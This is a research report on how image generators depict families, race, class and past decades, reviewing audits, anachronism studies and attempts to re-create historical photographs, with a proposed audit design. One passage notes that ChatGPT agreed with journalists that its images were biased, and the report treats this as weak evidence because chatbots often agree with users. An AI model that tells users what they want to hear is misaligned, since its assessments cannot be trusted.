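| 1970s | color photograph, 91% | color photograph, 85% | color photograph, 33% | illustration, 70% |
| 1990s | color photograph, 95% | color photograph, 96% | illustration, 50% | illustration, 56% |

Pictures from FLUX.1 and SD3 shift from monochrome to color around the 1950s. About half of the pictures for that decade are monochrome, compared with 75% or more for the earlier decades. This roughly follows the history of photography, in which color film gradually replaced black and white.

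For the last column, the researchers asked SDXL for "a photorealistic image" and added the negative prompt "black and white image", which tells the model what to avoid. Monochrome was no longer the most common style in any of the three early decades, but SDXL replaced it with paintings and illustrations rather than color photographs. For the 17th century, 83% of the pictures still looked like engravings despite the request for photorealism. A few of the "illustrations" may have been closer to photographs, because the classifier was trained on human art rather than generated pictures. Even so, SDXL seems to have had trouble combining "photorealistic", "color" and "1930s".

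The racial counts are also less certain for the decades in which monochrome pictures are most common, because FairFace can still use the lightness of the skin and the shape of the face but not the hue. People have the same difficulty when they try to identify a family's race from an old black-and-white snapshot.

### Smartphones in the 1930s

To look for anachronisms, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić first used a language model to list things that might wrongly appear in each scene and write a yes-or-no question about each one. For someone listening to music in the 18th century, the list might include headphones. They then used three vision-language models (GPT-4o, LLaMA 3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL) to answer the questions about each image, and counted an anachronism if at least two models detected it.

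The researchers kept two scores for each type of object. Frequency is the share of all a model's pictures for a period that contain the object. Severity is the same share, counting only pictures for which the language model had suggested the object. Modern ironing equipment is rare overall because few prompts involve ironing. But when the prompt was for a person ironing in the 17th century, modern equipment appeared in all ten of SD3's pictures, seven of FLUX.1's and two of SDXL's, so the activity evidently influenced the pictures more than the date did.

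SD3 had the most anachronisms, with at least one in 25% of its 1930s pictures and 10% of its 1990s pictures. FLUX.1 followed a milder version of the same pattern, and SDXL stayed between 3.3% and 6.4% in every decade. Some of the improvement towards the 1990s is automatic, because modern objects such as televisions would be out of place in the 1910s but not in the 1990s.

Clothing was the most frequent anachronism, and unlike ironing equipment, it can appear in almost any picture of a family. These automated judges are probably worst at detecting this kind of error, according to newer evidence. In *AnachroBench*, Park, Lim and colleagues (2026) used an image model to insert a modern object, such as a golf cart or a helicopter, into a copy of each of 1,600 photographs taken between 1870 and 1929. They asked 18 vision-language models whether the object was there, and separately whether the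 scene was consistent with the stated country and period.

All three HistVis judges were fairly good at detecting the objects. LLaMA 3.2 was right about both pictures in a pair at least 88% of the time in every country. The models were much worse at identifying a scene as inconsistent because it contained a modern object. When GPT-4o had detected the object, it rejected the scene as inconsistent only 73.8% of the time. The figure was 35.3% for Qwen2.5-VL and 22.8% for LLaMA 3.2, compared with 88.9% for human evaluators. In one example, a model detected a drone and still accepted the scene as France before 1920.

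Most of the HistVis questions avoid this weakness because they ask whether a particular object is present, but the clothing question asks whether someone is wearing "modern clothing styles not typical for the 19th century", which requires a judgment about history. On such questions, a majority vote might make the results worse. If the three models failed independently at the rates that Park and colleagues measured, at least two would reject an anachronistic scene only about 39% of the time, barely half as often as GPT-4o alone. The real rate of wrong clothing in HistVis could therefore be higher than reported.

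De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić found the reverse in their own data, where the vote matched human judgment better than a single model did. They had crowdsourced participants examine SD3's pictures and kept the 680 that had three answers from reliable participants. The automated method agreed with the majority of participants on 72% of these. How good that is depends on how often the participants saw an anachronism. If they saw one in a quarter of the pictures, a method that always answered "no" would have agreed with them 75% of the time.

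A smaller project on Scandinavia found the same mixture of period style and modern objects. For *On the Historical Gaze of Generative AI* (2025), Stjernholm, Eriksson and Mohammadi Norén tried out prompts in Stable Diffusion to explore how it depicts the 1930s. They interpreted the pictures closely instead of counting them. According to Malmö University's *AI produces stereotypical and anachronistic images when portraying the past*, a prompt for women talking on the phone produced convincing black-and-white photographs of women in period clothes, holding mobile phones. Mohammadi Norén attributes this to training pictures that come largely from recent decades.

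Naming the region also brought in clichés about it. Images of cycling in Scandinavia nearly always had Norwegian mountains in the background, and Stjernholm and colleagues write of an "algorithmic tourist gaze". Adding a country to the prompt to fix the baseline problem may have the same effect. "A Norwegian family in the 1930s" specifies which census to use, but the image may have a clichéd setting, such as a fjord.

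### Class, families and commercial systems

HistVis doesn't measure class. Its pictures show kitchens, clothes, tools and streets, but the researchers didn't rate how rich or poor any of them looked, so the dataset can't confirm or refute Meyer's impression that generators tend to depict middle-class suburbia.

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić also acknowledge that universal activities may leave out details that matter in a particular setting, that their choice of periods was somewhat arbitrary, and that face classifiers reduce race and gender to a few fixed categories. Their main reply, which is fair, is that the method works with any generator. It could easily be adapted to families by replacing "a person" with "a family", naming a country, and using that country's census as the baseline. About 140 pictures from one prompt would be enough to estimate a white share near 90% to within 5 points.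 Human raters could record the housing and apparent relationships at the same time.

The age of the models is a more serious weakness. All three date from 2023 or 2024, and most people now use commercial systems that may rewrite the prompt or search the web before generating an image. No one seems to have made a comparable count of the people in those systems' pictures of past decades.

The nearest equivalent is an audit of AI images of buildings. In *Architecture inside the mirage*, Magrill, Gornstein and colleagues (2026) gave 30 prompts for architectural styles and features to Adobe Firefly, DALL·E 3, Google's Imagen 3, Microsoft's image generator and Midjourney. They collected four pictures per prompt from each system in January 2025, and two architectural historians judged whether each picture was accurate. On average, 42% were accurate, ranging from 32% for Microsoft's generator to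 52% for Imagen 3. Pictures of common styles were accurate more often than pictures of rare ones.

The systems tended to add too much ornament and to confuse medieval styles with their 19th-century revivals. They drew 95% of ornate Corinthian column capitals correctly but only 5% of the plainer Doric and Ionic ones, some of which had Corinthian leaves. Magrill and colleagues didn't test ordinary houses. If the same tendency extends to ordinary houses, a generator might make a farm laborer's cabin or a factory worker's row house look grander than it was, which would misrepresent class as well as architecture.

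General benchmarks are beginning to cover the past, but they could reward stereotypes. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) includes a checklist question on whether an image accurately reflects the "iconic elements" of a historical period, such as its technology, clothing, architecture and lifestyle. For the 1950s, a grader would probably accept an image of a white family beside a new car in a suburban driveway, but might find nothing iconic in an equally accurate image of a Black family in a rented apartment with ten-year-old furniture.

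## Audits of prompts about families and about income

Several research teams have asked image generators for pictures of families, and others have asked for pictures of rich and poor people, but their prompts rarely name a decade. The results therefore mostly show what a generator draws when the prompt doesn't include words such as "in the 1950s".

### Loving families and divorced families

*Hidden Bias in the Machine* (Porikli and Porikli, 2025) compared family descriptions with a positive tone, such as "a loving family", to ones with a negative tone, such as "a divorced family". The study covered 160 topics in all, with over 16,000 pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1. Several people labeled the pictures by race and, for most topics, by gender, age and body type.

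| Model and tone of family prompt | White | Black | East Asian | Latino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, positive | 90% | 3% | 7% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, negative | 29% | 2% | 19% | 40% |
| FLUX.1, positive | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FLUX.1, negative | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The two models have different problems. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasIG*, call them ignorance and discrimination. A model shows ignorance if it draws too many people from the same group whether the prompt is flattering or not, and discrimination if it gives one group the flattering prompts and another the unflattering ones. Let $p$ and $q$ be a group's shares in the pictures for the two kinds of prompt, and $p'$ and $q'$ the baseline shares. Then

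$$(p-p')(q-q') > 0 \ \text{indicates ignorance}, \qquad (p-p')(q-q') < 0 \ \text{discrimination}.$$

Compared with the United States today, where about 58% of people are non-Hispanic white, FLUX.1's families show ignorance and Stable Diffusion 1.5's show discrimination. An audit that pooled the two kinds of prompt would miss the discrimination, because Stable Diffusion's average would be about 60% white, close to the US figure.

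Luo and colleagues tested eight open models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, on 12 pairs of opposites such as "rich" and "poor". All eight had combined scores between 0.63 and 0.66 on a scale from 0 (pure ignorance) to 1 (pure discrimination). They take this as evidence that bias does not come only from a shortage of minority faces in the training data, because a shortage alone would affect both halves of a pair.

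Porikli and Porikli's figures for FLUX.1 probably come from a small sample. The percentages for families, emotions and life events are all multiples of five, which would happen if the labelers counted about 20 pictures in each group. If so, 90% and 95% differ by one picture. The drop from 90% to 29% in Stable Diffusion is too large to dismiss as an effect of a small sample, although the paper doesn't report how often the labelers agreed.

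The paper also includes 8,000 pictures from Google image search for the same prompts. Race varied much less between positive and negative prompts in the search results, including those for families, but Porikli and Porikli give no percentages. Google chooses and ranks what it shows, so its results aren't a sample of the pictures the models learned from.

If the pattern in Stable Diffusion carried over to pictures of the past, it could be hard to detect. By the 1960 census figures, roughly seven in ten American children who lived with one parent were white, but the census then counted most Latino people as white. If a set of pictures was 29% white and 40% Latino, a researcher who merged the two categories to match the census would get 69% and conclude that the pictures were accurate, even though Latino families were a small minority of American families at the time.

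### Parents, couples and relatives

The labels provide little information about who belongs to these families. In Stable Diffusion's positive family pictures, 19% of the people were young, 52% were adults and 29% were seniors. In a picture of a married couple with two small children, half the people would be young, so either the pictures contained few children or the labelers recorded only the most prominent person in each.

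Kalluri's observation that no generated family seemed to have two mothers or two fathers comes from an earlier project. For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 pictures for each of ten descriptions. They described the results for "a happy couple" and "a happy family" as "straight-passing". They saw the same pattern on the first page of results from DALL·E, which already had measures to diversify skin tones. They judged this by looking at the pictures and did not count family types.

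Even finding no families with two mothers or two fathers in 100 pictures would be weak evidence that the model showed too few of them. If 3% of the families a model drew had same-sex parents, the chance of seeing none in 100 pictures would be $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%. The true share among American families with children is below 3%, so a model that matched it would have a higher chance of showing none. Bianchi and colleagues object that such pictures alienate people whose families never appear in them, an objection that doesn't depend on the proportions. For the 1950s, nobody could check the proportions, because the census did not identify same-sex couples.

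A classroom exercise suggests that a newer commercial system still had this default. *Surfacing bias in AI-generated images*, a teaching page with screenshots from August 2025, reports that Google's Gemini usually responded to "a happy family" with a white heterosexual couple, one son and one daughter, but it gives no counts. If a generator drew this family every time, half the people would be male and half female, so an audit of gender alone would show perfect balance even though every family had the same makeup.

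Safety filters can also affect an audit's results, so an audit should count refusals as well as pictures. Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Straightening Generative AI*, studied how queer artists use these systems. One artist asked DALL·E 3 for "intimacy" 24 times, and its moderation system refused five of the requests. The artist arranged the results over a photograph of two men kissing and left gaps for the refusals, as if the system might have refused to draw queer intimacy. The prompt didn't mention anyone's sex, so the refusals don't show that the filter treated same-sex couples differently.

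Image generators have trouble with interracial couples even when the prompt specifies each person's race. Luo and colleagues found that all eight models struggled with prompts about social relations, a category that includes couples. In their example, models failed to draw "one East Asian husband with one White wife" but succeeded when the races were reversed. They say the two kinds of marriage are about equally common, which is doubtful for the United States, where Asian women marry someone of another race considerably more often than Asian men do. Showing the more common pairing more often might therefore be realistic when the prompt leaves race open, but models should still follow a prompt that specifies it. Otherwise, someone who wants a picture of their grandparents as a married couple in 1955 may be unable to get it.

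The automated labeler in BiasIG was right about 98% of the time on 1,000 test pictures, but the test covered only the main person in each picture. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the labeler is less reliable for some scenes with several people, and most pictures of families show several people.

Portraits of single people may also be a poor guide to how a model draws groups. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026) found that for job prompts such as "a group of nurses", models tend to give everyone in a picture a similar race and gender. It also cites an earlier test in which over 74% of DALL·E 3's pictures of two people matched stereotypes about gender and work, although the model could avoid these stereotypes when it drew one person.

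Some resemblance between family members is correct. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön's remedy locates each person while the picture is still forming and steers each one towards a randomly chosen race and gender. This makes sense for pictures of nurses, but in pictures of families it would produce parents and children who seem unrelated, and often two fathers or two mothers by accident.

No counts of single-parent or three-generation families in generated pictures have turned up. Porikli and Porikli came closest with a prompt for "a divorced family", but they recorded the race of the people in those pictures and not which parent was present. So it's unclear whether generators draw such families too rarely, or how often an elderly woman in a picture is meant to be a grandmother.

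### Income and skin tone

In *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026) measured how wording about income changes the faces in generated portraits. They asked three commercial generators for ID photographs of people in 210 occupations, describing each person as "from a high income family" or "from a low income family". The prompts in each pair differed only in the income wording. They obtained 2,515 usable portraits.

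Colorism means treating people differently according to how dark their skin is, including people of the same race. Maurya and colleagues therefore measured skin tone instead of race, using the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). They counted tones 1 to 5 as light.

| | Light skin, high income | Light skin, low income | Mean tone, high income | Mean tone, low income | Effect size |
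|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 100% | 83.7% | 2.88 | 4.42 | 1.57 |
| GPT-5 Image mini | 97.9% | 59.7% | 3.52 | 5.13 | 1.82 |
| Grok 2 Image | 91.4% | 65.0% | 4.26 | 5.06 | 0.70 |

The effect size is Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two means divided by the typical spread within each group. If the tones followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen high-income portrait from GPT-5 Image mini would be lighter than a randomly chosen low-income one about 90% of the time. For Grok, it would be lighter about 69% of the time; 50% would mean no difference.

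Half of the prompts also asked for a plain background, a neutral expression and no makeup. The gap between high and low income was somewhat smaller with these restrictions, but most of it remained, and chance could explain the reduction. So the main cause of the gap can't be that generators put poor people in dim rooms or under a hot sun.

Maurya and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, a language model that can read images, to label skin tone in the generated portraits. When sorting real photographs into light, medium and dark, the model agreed with the reference labels 81% of the time, compared with 59% for 60 volunteers. Its ratings of the real photographs were off by an average of 0.93 points. Random errors of this size would mostly cancel out over hundreds of portraits, but a consistent error would not, for instance if the model rated the same skin as darker when the person wore shabby clothes.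 The paper doesn't test for this.

The study also has no real-world baseline. Lighter-skinned people earn more on average in many countries, so some difference between the groups would be accurate. It shows that the generators link income to skin tone, but not that they exaggerate the real link.

The link between poverty and dark skin was stronger in older models, at least in the examples that Bianchi and colleagues published. Stable Diffusion drew "a poor person" with dark skin, and mostly continued to do so when asked for a poor white person, sometimes adding blue eyes. This would be a serious fault in pictures of the American past, since 72% of poor Americans in 1959 were white. A user who wanted a white sharecropper's family from the Depression might not have got one. In the newer systems that Maurya and colleagues tested, most low-income portraits showed people with light skin, so the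 association now shifts the mix of faces rather than determining every face. Neither study used a prompt with a date, though, and a prompt for the 1930s could bring in different associations, such as those from well-known photographs of white farm families.

### Coding class from homes and possessions

Skin tone isn't a class marker, and a plain ID photograph shows almost no signs of class. A family picture usually shows some, because it includes clothes and often part of a home.

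Bianchi and colleagues found that the homes Stable Diffusion generated depended heavily on who lived in them. Prompts for an African man and his "fancy house" or "mansion" still produced a simple hut or a broken building. Asking for a wealthy African man and his house put the man in a suit but didn't change the house. When the prompt named no location, all of the backyards and 96% of the kitchens most closely resembled those generated for North America. A prompt for a 1950s family that names no country may therefore produce an American home as well as American-looking people.

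In *GeoDiv*, Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate 160,000 generated pictures of ten everyday things, including houses, cars, stoves and backyards, in 16 countries. It rated each picture on two five-point scales, one for affluence, from impoverished to luxurious, and one for maintenance, from severely damaged to excellent. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.76 for affluence and 0.69 for maintenance.

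The choice of model affected apparent wealth about as much as the choice of country. FLUX.1's pictures had a mean affluence score of 3.82, compared with 2.41 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Averaged over four models, pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia scored 2.31, while those of Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom scored 3.53. If a study found that image generators make the 1950s look rich, that result could easily be specific to one model.

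To measure how widely the ratings spread, Basu and colleagues used

$$D = \frac{e^{H} - 1}{k - 1},$$

where $H$ is the Shannon entropy of the ratings, here in its unscaled form, and $k$ is the number of levels. A value of 0 means that every picture got the same rating, and 1 means that all levels were equally common. The models averaged about 0.35 for affluence. This is equivalent to using only $1 + 4 \times 0.35 = 2.4$ of the five levels evenly. For maintenance, FLUX.1 scored 0.15, or 1.6 levels, because almost everything it drew was in excellent condition.

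A set of real photographs collected from people around the world scored far higher than the generated pictures on maintenance (0.61) but not much higher on affluence. The narrow range of wealth in the generated pictures may therefore come partly from the scale, or from what people choose to photograph, and not only from the generators. The generated pictures most clearly lack the worn paint and patched clothes seen in real homes.

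Gengler (2024), in *Sexism, Racism, and Classism*, rated people instead of objects and found that generators overwhelmingly depicted them as upper class. But the study's 180 pictures came from three prompts about power, success and beauty, which are close to requests for wealth, so they provide little evidence of how generators depict ordinary families.

Coders can agree about every object in a picture and still disagree about class, partly because wealth and upkeep don't always go together. In Basu and colleagues' examples, a clay pot in Nigeria scored 1 for affluence but 4 for maintenance, and a dusty luxury sports car in Egypt scored 5 for affluence but 2 for maintenance. Coders with only one scale would disagree in the same way about a 1950s picture of a spotless but nearly empty kitchen.

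Another reason is that the possessions that indicate wealth differ from place to place. *Beyond surveys* (2025), a study that mapped wealth in rural China from satellite and street pictures, used the size and quality of houses, cars, motorcycles and air conditioning as markers. It treated motorcycles as a slightly weaker sign of wealth than cars. Few American coders would choose the same list. What an object indicates also changes over time, sometimes within a decade. About 9% of American households had a television in 1950 and 87% in 1960, so a television in a picture of "the 1950s" could indicate a rich family or an ordinary one.

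Many pictures don't contain enough information to judge a family's income. A family in good clothes in front of a studio backdrop could have almost any income. *From Pixels to Urban Policy-Intelligence* (2025), which studies the lasting effects of discriminatory mortgage lending in American cities, has a language model estimate local poverty from pictures of buildings. Its instructions require the model to list visible signs of deprivation before choosing one of five bands or "unknown", and forbid conclusions about individual people. Coders of family pictures can't follow that last rule, but they could record the objects before judging the family and allow "cannot tell" as an answer.

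A correlation of 0.76 between two raters means that they put pictures in a similar order, but one of them might still rate every picture a full point higher. That difference hardly matters when comparing two generators, but it matters a great deal when estimating whether 18% of the families look poor.

### A design for a combined audit

No audit found for this report covers decade, family, race and class together. The closest is Turing Post's *Generations Through AI's Lens*, a newsletter study of over 1,200 pictures of baby boomers, Generation X, millennials and Generation Z from four generators. In Stable Diffusion's pictures, people of color made up 47% of millennials and 63% of Generation Z, while only 3% of the pictures of the two older generations included an Asian person. But the prompts named a generation, not a period, so a picture of a "boomer" could show a child in 1955 or a pensioner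 today. The study didn't examine family structure or measure class.

A combined audit could use 15 prompts of the form "A [blank, poor or wealthy] family in the United States in the [1930s, 1950s, 1970s or 1990s]", including versions with no date. The prompts should omit words such as "happy" and "typical", since the results for loving and divorced families show how much tone can matter. Ten further prompts, with the same date options, would specify a Black or a white family without mentioning income, to test whether race changes the home or the number of parents. Luo and colleagues found a side effect of this kind when adding "South Asian" to a prompt for a tennis player reduced the share of women in SDXL Turbo's pictures from 51% to 22%.

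For commercial systems, each request should start in a new conversation with personalization turned off, and the researcher should save the rewritten prompt if the system reveals it. Two coders who don't know which prompt or generator produced a picture would then fill in a sheet like this one:

| Item | What the coder records | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Race | A category for each person, or "cannot tell" | Census share of families |
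| Family structure | Adults, children and elderly people; apparent couple or single parent | Census family types |
| Home | Farmhouse, detached house, row house, apartment, or not visible | Census of housing |
| Possessions | Car, television, refrigerator, telephone | Share of households that owned each |
| Upkeep | Five-point scale | None; compare prompts with each other |
| Overall class | Poor, middling, wealthy, or "cannot tell" | Poverty rate, with the adjustment below |

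The last row is the hardest to audit because the poverty rate measures income and coders see only objects. To find out how many poor households they recognize, coders could first practice on photographs of homes where the household's income is known, such as those in the Dollar Street collection. If they recognized 60% of poor households and never mistook others for poor, they would count only 11% of families as poor in a set of images that accurately reflected the 1960 rate of 18%. Dollar Street shows recent homes, so a historian would have to assemble a similar set of photographs for each decade.

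Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, provide a good model for the comparison with the census. They generated 100 portraits for each of 150 prompts that named an American place, an occupation or a surname, and compared the racial mix with census data for each one. Their measure is the total variation distance,

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{x}|P(x) - Q(x)|,$$

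where $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are the shares of category $x$ in the pictures and in the baseline. It equals the fraction of pictures that would have to change category for the two to match. On average it was 0.31 for FLUX.1 Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast, and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. All three drew too few Black people.

The same measure works for family structure. Suppose a generator drew 98 couples with children and 2 without. Compared with the 100 families from 1960 (52 couples with children, 36 without, 5 single parents and 7 others), the distance would be

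$$\frac{|98-52| + |2-36| + |0-5| + |0-7|}{2 \times 100} = 0.46.$$

Most of that distance comes from couples without children at home, whom many users wouldn't imagine when they ask for "a family". If the baseline included only families with children, the distance would fall to about 0.09. The researcher should choose between these baselines before seeing the images.

Human coders would still sometimes disagree about race. Two members of Mucher's team had a kappa of 0.79 on a sample of 300 portraits, which is good, but agreement among them and the automated classifier on the Hispanic category was only 0.46. For pictures of the 1950s, it would be safer to report results with and without a separate Latino category.

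The number of pictures needed depends on how small a difference the audit has to detect. If a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ pictures show white families, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval of

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

Suppose 47 of 50 generated families are white. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 98% and includes the 1950 census figure of 89.5%, so the generator might match the population. If 190 of 200 families are white, the interval is about 91% to 97%, which excludes the census figure. The white share is almost the same in both samples (94% and 95%), but only the larger sample shows that the generator's share is too high.

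The count must be of families and not faces. If each of the 200 pictures shows four people, the audit has 800 faces, but members of a family usually share a race. With a correlation of $\rho$ between people in the same picture, $m$ people in each of $n$ pictures are worth only

$$\frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent people. For $\rho = 0.9$ that is about 216, hardly more than the number of pictures. Treating all 800 as independent would make the interval about half as wide as it should be.

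Even 200 pictures may be too few, because 89.5% is the white share of people, and the white share of families was probably closer to 91%, at the edge of the interval. If 380 of 400 pictures show white families, the interval narrows to between 92.4% and 96.7%, and the conclusion is the same with either share. At 400 pictures for each of the 25 prompts, the audit would need 10,000 pictures per generator, a quarter of the number Basu and colleagues made with each of theirs.

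## Attempts to re-create real photographs of the past

A few people have compared individual generated pictures with real photographs, rather than counting what appears in thousands of generated ones. They describe a known photograph in words, give the description to a generator and look at how the result differs from the original. Because the original serves as the baseline, nobody has to argue about what the baseline should be.

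Suppose the original photograph shows a Black farmer with his wife and daughter, but the generated family is white. If the caption used as the prompt didn't mention race, the mismatch reveals a default, as in an audit. If the caption specified a Black family, the generator failed to follow the prompt. A reader needs the exact caption as well as both pictures to tell which happened.

### *A Generated Family of Man*

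The most extensive project of this kind appears to be the Flickr Foundation's *A Generated Family of Man* (2023). It re-creates photographs from *The Family of Man*, an exhibition that Edward Steichen curated at the Museum of Modern Art in New York in 1955 to show what people around the world have in common. The exhibition had 503 photographs from 68 countries, and the catalogue has 484, mostly from the 1930s to the 1950s.

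Two design students, Juwon Jung and Maya Osaka, made the new pictures in the summer of 2023 with Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, which then ran on OpenAI's DALL·E 2. Osaka writes in *Creating A Generated Family of Man* (2023) that they spent about four weeks trying to re-create roughly 250 of the photographs, each in two ways. For one version, they wrote the caption themselves and allowed themselves at most two attempts. For the other, they gave a screenshot of the photograph to ImageToCaption, an AI tool that writes social media posts, and entered one of its captions into the image generator. They made about 500 pictures, and the book contains a selection.

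One of the originals shows an Austrian family at a meal. In *When Past Meets Predictive*, an interview with the students, McKenna says that the generator produced stock food and clothes. The students had to "trick" it into a closer match by describing details such as the communal bowl in the center of the table. They also added their own interpretations of the photographs, including "working-class" and "melancholic". The caption in the book describes a working-class family of two men, a woman and four children eating porridge from a single metal pot.

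A prompt for a family meal evidently wasn't enough to produce a poor household. But the book doesn't include the earlier wording, and it's impossible to tell which of the added words made the difference. Both versions of the captions for a girl photographed by Dorothea Lange mention "worn out" clothing and "dirt stains", so they don't show what the generator would have drawn without these signs of poverty.

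The machine-written captions left out most of what a historian would want to keep:

| Original photograph | Details in the students' caption | Machine-written caption |
|---|---|---|
| Austrian family at a meal | Working class, porridge, one shared pot | "a feast fit for kings and queens" |
| Black American mother with two children | Black, 1950s, somber expressions | The beauty of simplicity and the tenderness of motherhood |
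| Girl photographed by Lange | Worn-out clothes, dirt stains, grave look | A "vibrant spirit" and "youthful elegance" |
| Farm workers cutting lettuce | Filipino, crouching in a field | "mighty elephants" leaving footprints |
| Dead American soldier in a trench | Face down, helmet, rifle in the ground | A moment in "nature's embrace" |

None of these five machine-written captions mentions a race, a country, a decade or poverty, so the image generator had to fill in those details. The resulting pictures therefore test both the captioning tool and the image generator. The captioning tool had already turned the porridge into a feast and the farm workers into elephants before the image generator drew anything. McKenna describes a loop in which cheerful captions led to dreamy, aspirational pictures. For a photograph of a grieving soldier in Korea, the captioning tool wrote about a peaceful afternoon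 with a "best buddy" and added hashtags about a dog, although the photograph had no dog.

The students' captions date the lettuce workers to around 1950, but Lange took that photograph in 1935. Most of the captions specify "1940s" or "around 1950", so the project provides little evidence of whether the generator can distinguish between decades. Osaka writes that "black and white" and "grainy" were key parts of the captions, so the pictures' period look came partly from the students' wording, whereas De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić found that naming a decade could produce that look by itself.

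Jung (2023) reports in *Making A Generated Family of Man* that the generator sometimes kept drawing people of the wrong ethnicity through four or five versions of a caption in which students had specified it, but doesn't say how often this happened. The project's limit was two versions, so these cases probably come from the early experiments.

Jung also shows some close matches, including an elderly judge at his desk. The students wrote three captions for this photograph. The first describes him holding a page open with one hand and a pen in the other, but the later two don't mention his hands or the pen. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from leaving out these details.

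### The look of the 2010s

The photography historian Helen Lewandowski reviewed the book in 2024. In her view, its pictures revive the commercial imagery of the late 2000s and 2010s, when stock photographs and social media posts filled the web with cheerful scenes of everyday life. In *Zombie Humanism, Generative AI Images, and Photography*, she uses "zombie humanism" to describe pictures that imitate the warmth of postwar photography without any connection to real people or events.

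One of her examples is Lewis Carroll's 1860 photograph of Alice Liddell, the girl who inspired *Alice in Wonderland*. From the students' caption, the generator produced a girl who looks to Lewandowski like someone dressed as Alice from Disney's 2010 film. The girl's flower crown seems to contain gerbera daisies, which British gardeners did not grow until the 1890s. Lewandowski also points to the dead soldier, whom the generator turned into a blonde woman in a field, as if in a lifestyle magazine.

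These examples don't show that the generator itself is biased toward the 2010s. Alice was captioned as the inspiration for the book, which makes a resemblance to the film likely. The image of the woman in the field came from a caption written by a marketing tool. Lewandowski regards that tool as part of the same commercial culture, which is reasonable, but a user who describes a photograph carefully would not use it. A better test would use plain captions with a date and no other style words, and have historians of dress date the clothes and hair in the results.

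Her most convincing example is the 1943 photograph of German soldiers forcing Jewish families out of the Warsaw Ghetto. The students wrote this caption themselves. The generator drew a crowd of nearly identical men, seen from behind, with no children. It failed to follow the prompt by showing them from behind, because the caption put the camera in front of the people. But the caption mentions "civilians" without mentioning children, women or Jews, and the generator drew men by default.

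A face classifier would have detected few faces in a crowd seen from behind. Even with the faces visible, it would have measured the share of men but not whether the original showed families. Labels for race and gender also don't record mood, so a smiling mother with two children and a frightened one would get the same labels. An audit would also miss the shared pots, the detail that best shows how the Austrian family lived, unless its coding sheet included them.

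Close comparison can't show how often these failures happen. Even if the generator had drawn 90% of its 500 pictures faultlessly, the other 50 would have supplied enough failures for a book. The students also tried again when they disliked a result, so the selected pictures are better than a typical first attempt. Jung suggests running more trials per photograph, testing other generators, and repeating the exercise at intervals. The students could, for example, have generated 20 pictures from each unchanged caption and reported how many of the Warsaw crowds included a child.

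### Ezekiel Gillespie

Re-creation is harder when few photographs exist. Ezekiel Gillespie was a Black Milwaukee resident whose lawsuit secured the vote for Black men in Wisconsin in 1866. In March 2025, the Milwaukee Independent, a local news outlet, had only a couple of obscure portraits of him, so it tried to illustrate an article about him with DALL·E through ChatGPT.

The journalists generated 48 pictures and reported that none correctly depicted Gillespie as a Black man. Some were ambiguous and others showed a white man, despite explicit instructions about skin tone, hair and facial features. Full-length and distant views were worse than close-ups. Even when they asked only for a Black man and ChatGPT repeated the request correctly, the picture showed a white man. But they also described some results as fairly close to Gillespie's appearance, so the failure may have been less complete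 than the count suggests.

The journalists had found it easier to get pictures of Abraham Lincoln and Alexander Hamilton, and they attribute the difference to race. But Lincoln and Hamilton are also far more famous, and a model's training data probably includes thousands of pictures of each. Comparing Gillespie with an equally obscure white man of the 1860s, or Lincoln with Frederick Douglass, would have separated the effect of race from that of fame. The article also cites a ChatGPT response agreeing that the results were biased, but this is poor evidence because chatbot responses often agree with the user and ChatGPT had no special access to what DALL·E had learned.

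Fame can't explain why a request for a picture of a Black man produced a picture of a white man. The generator failed to follow the prompt, and if such failures were common, they would have affected anyone who wanted a picture of a Black family from a past decade.

The Milwaukee Independent tried again that spring with GPT-4o's image generation and reported success. The new system re-created one of the known photographs of Gillespie and produced four scenes that nobody had photographed, including election officials refusing him a ballot in 1865 and Gillespie leaving the courthouse after his victory. The journalists don't say how many attempts this took or whether they uploaded the original portrait, which would have made the task much easier.

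The accuracy of the four new scenes can be checked only against written records. The journalists call them historically faithful and want people to treat them as part of the archive. But they asked for the look of wet-plate photography, a process of the 1860s that usually required people to keep still for several seconds. A photographer of the time could hardly have captured a dispute at a polling station with it. Even if the pictures are right about Gillespie's race, they may mislead viewers into thinking a photographer was there.

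### The past as a style

Offert criticized this pattern of using an old photographic process to signal the past. In two of his October 2022 tests of DALL·E 2, he tried to re-create a work by giving the generator only a title and a date. For *Laocoön and His Sons*, an ancient sculpture of a priest and his sons in agony as serpents attack them, it produced a serene Black family. Offert attributes their race to OpenAI's early attempts to diversify its pictures. For "Tank Man, 1989", which refers to the lone protester who blocked a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square, DALL·E 2 produced a soldier looking proudly at a tank.

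Offert argues that such models can easily invent new content, such as an astronaut riding a horse, but struggle to separate a period from the media that recorded it. The generator therefore reproduces the look of the past but not the event. However, using only the two titles as prompts makes this a hard test. "Tank Man" could easily mean a member of a tank crew, and a full description of the photograph might have worked better.

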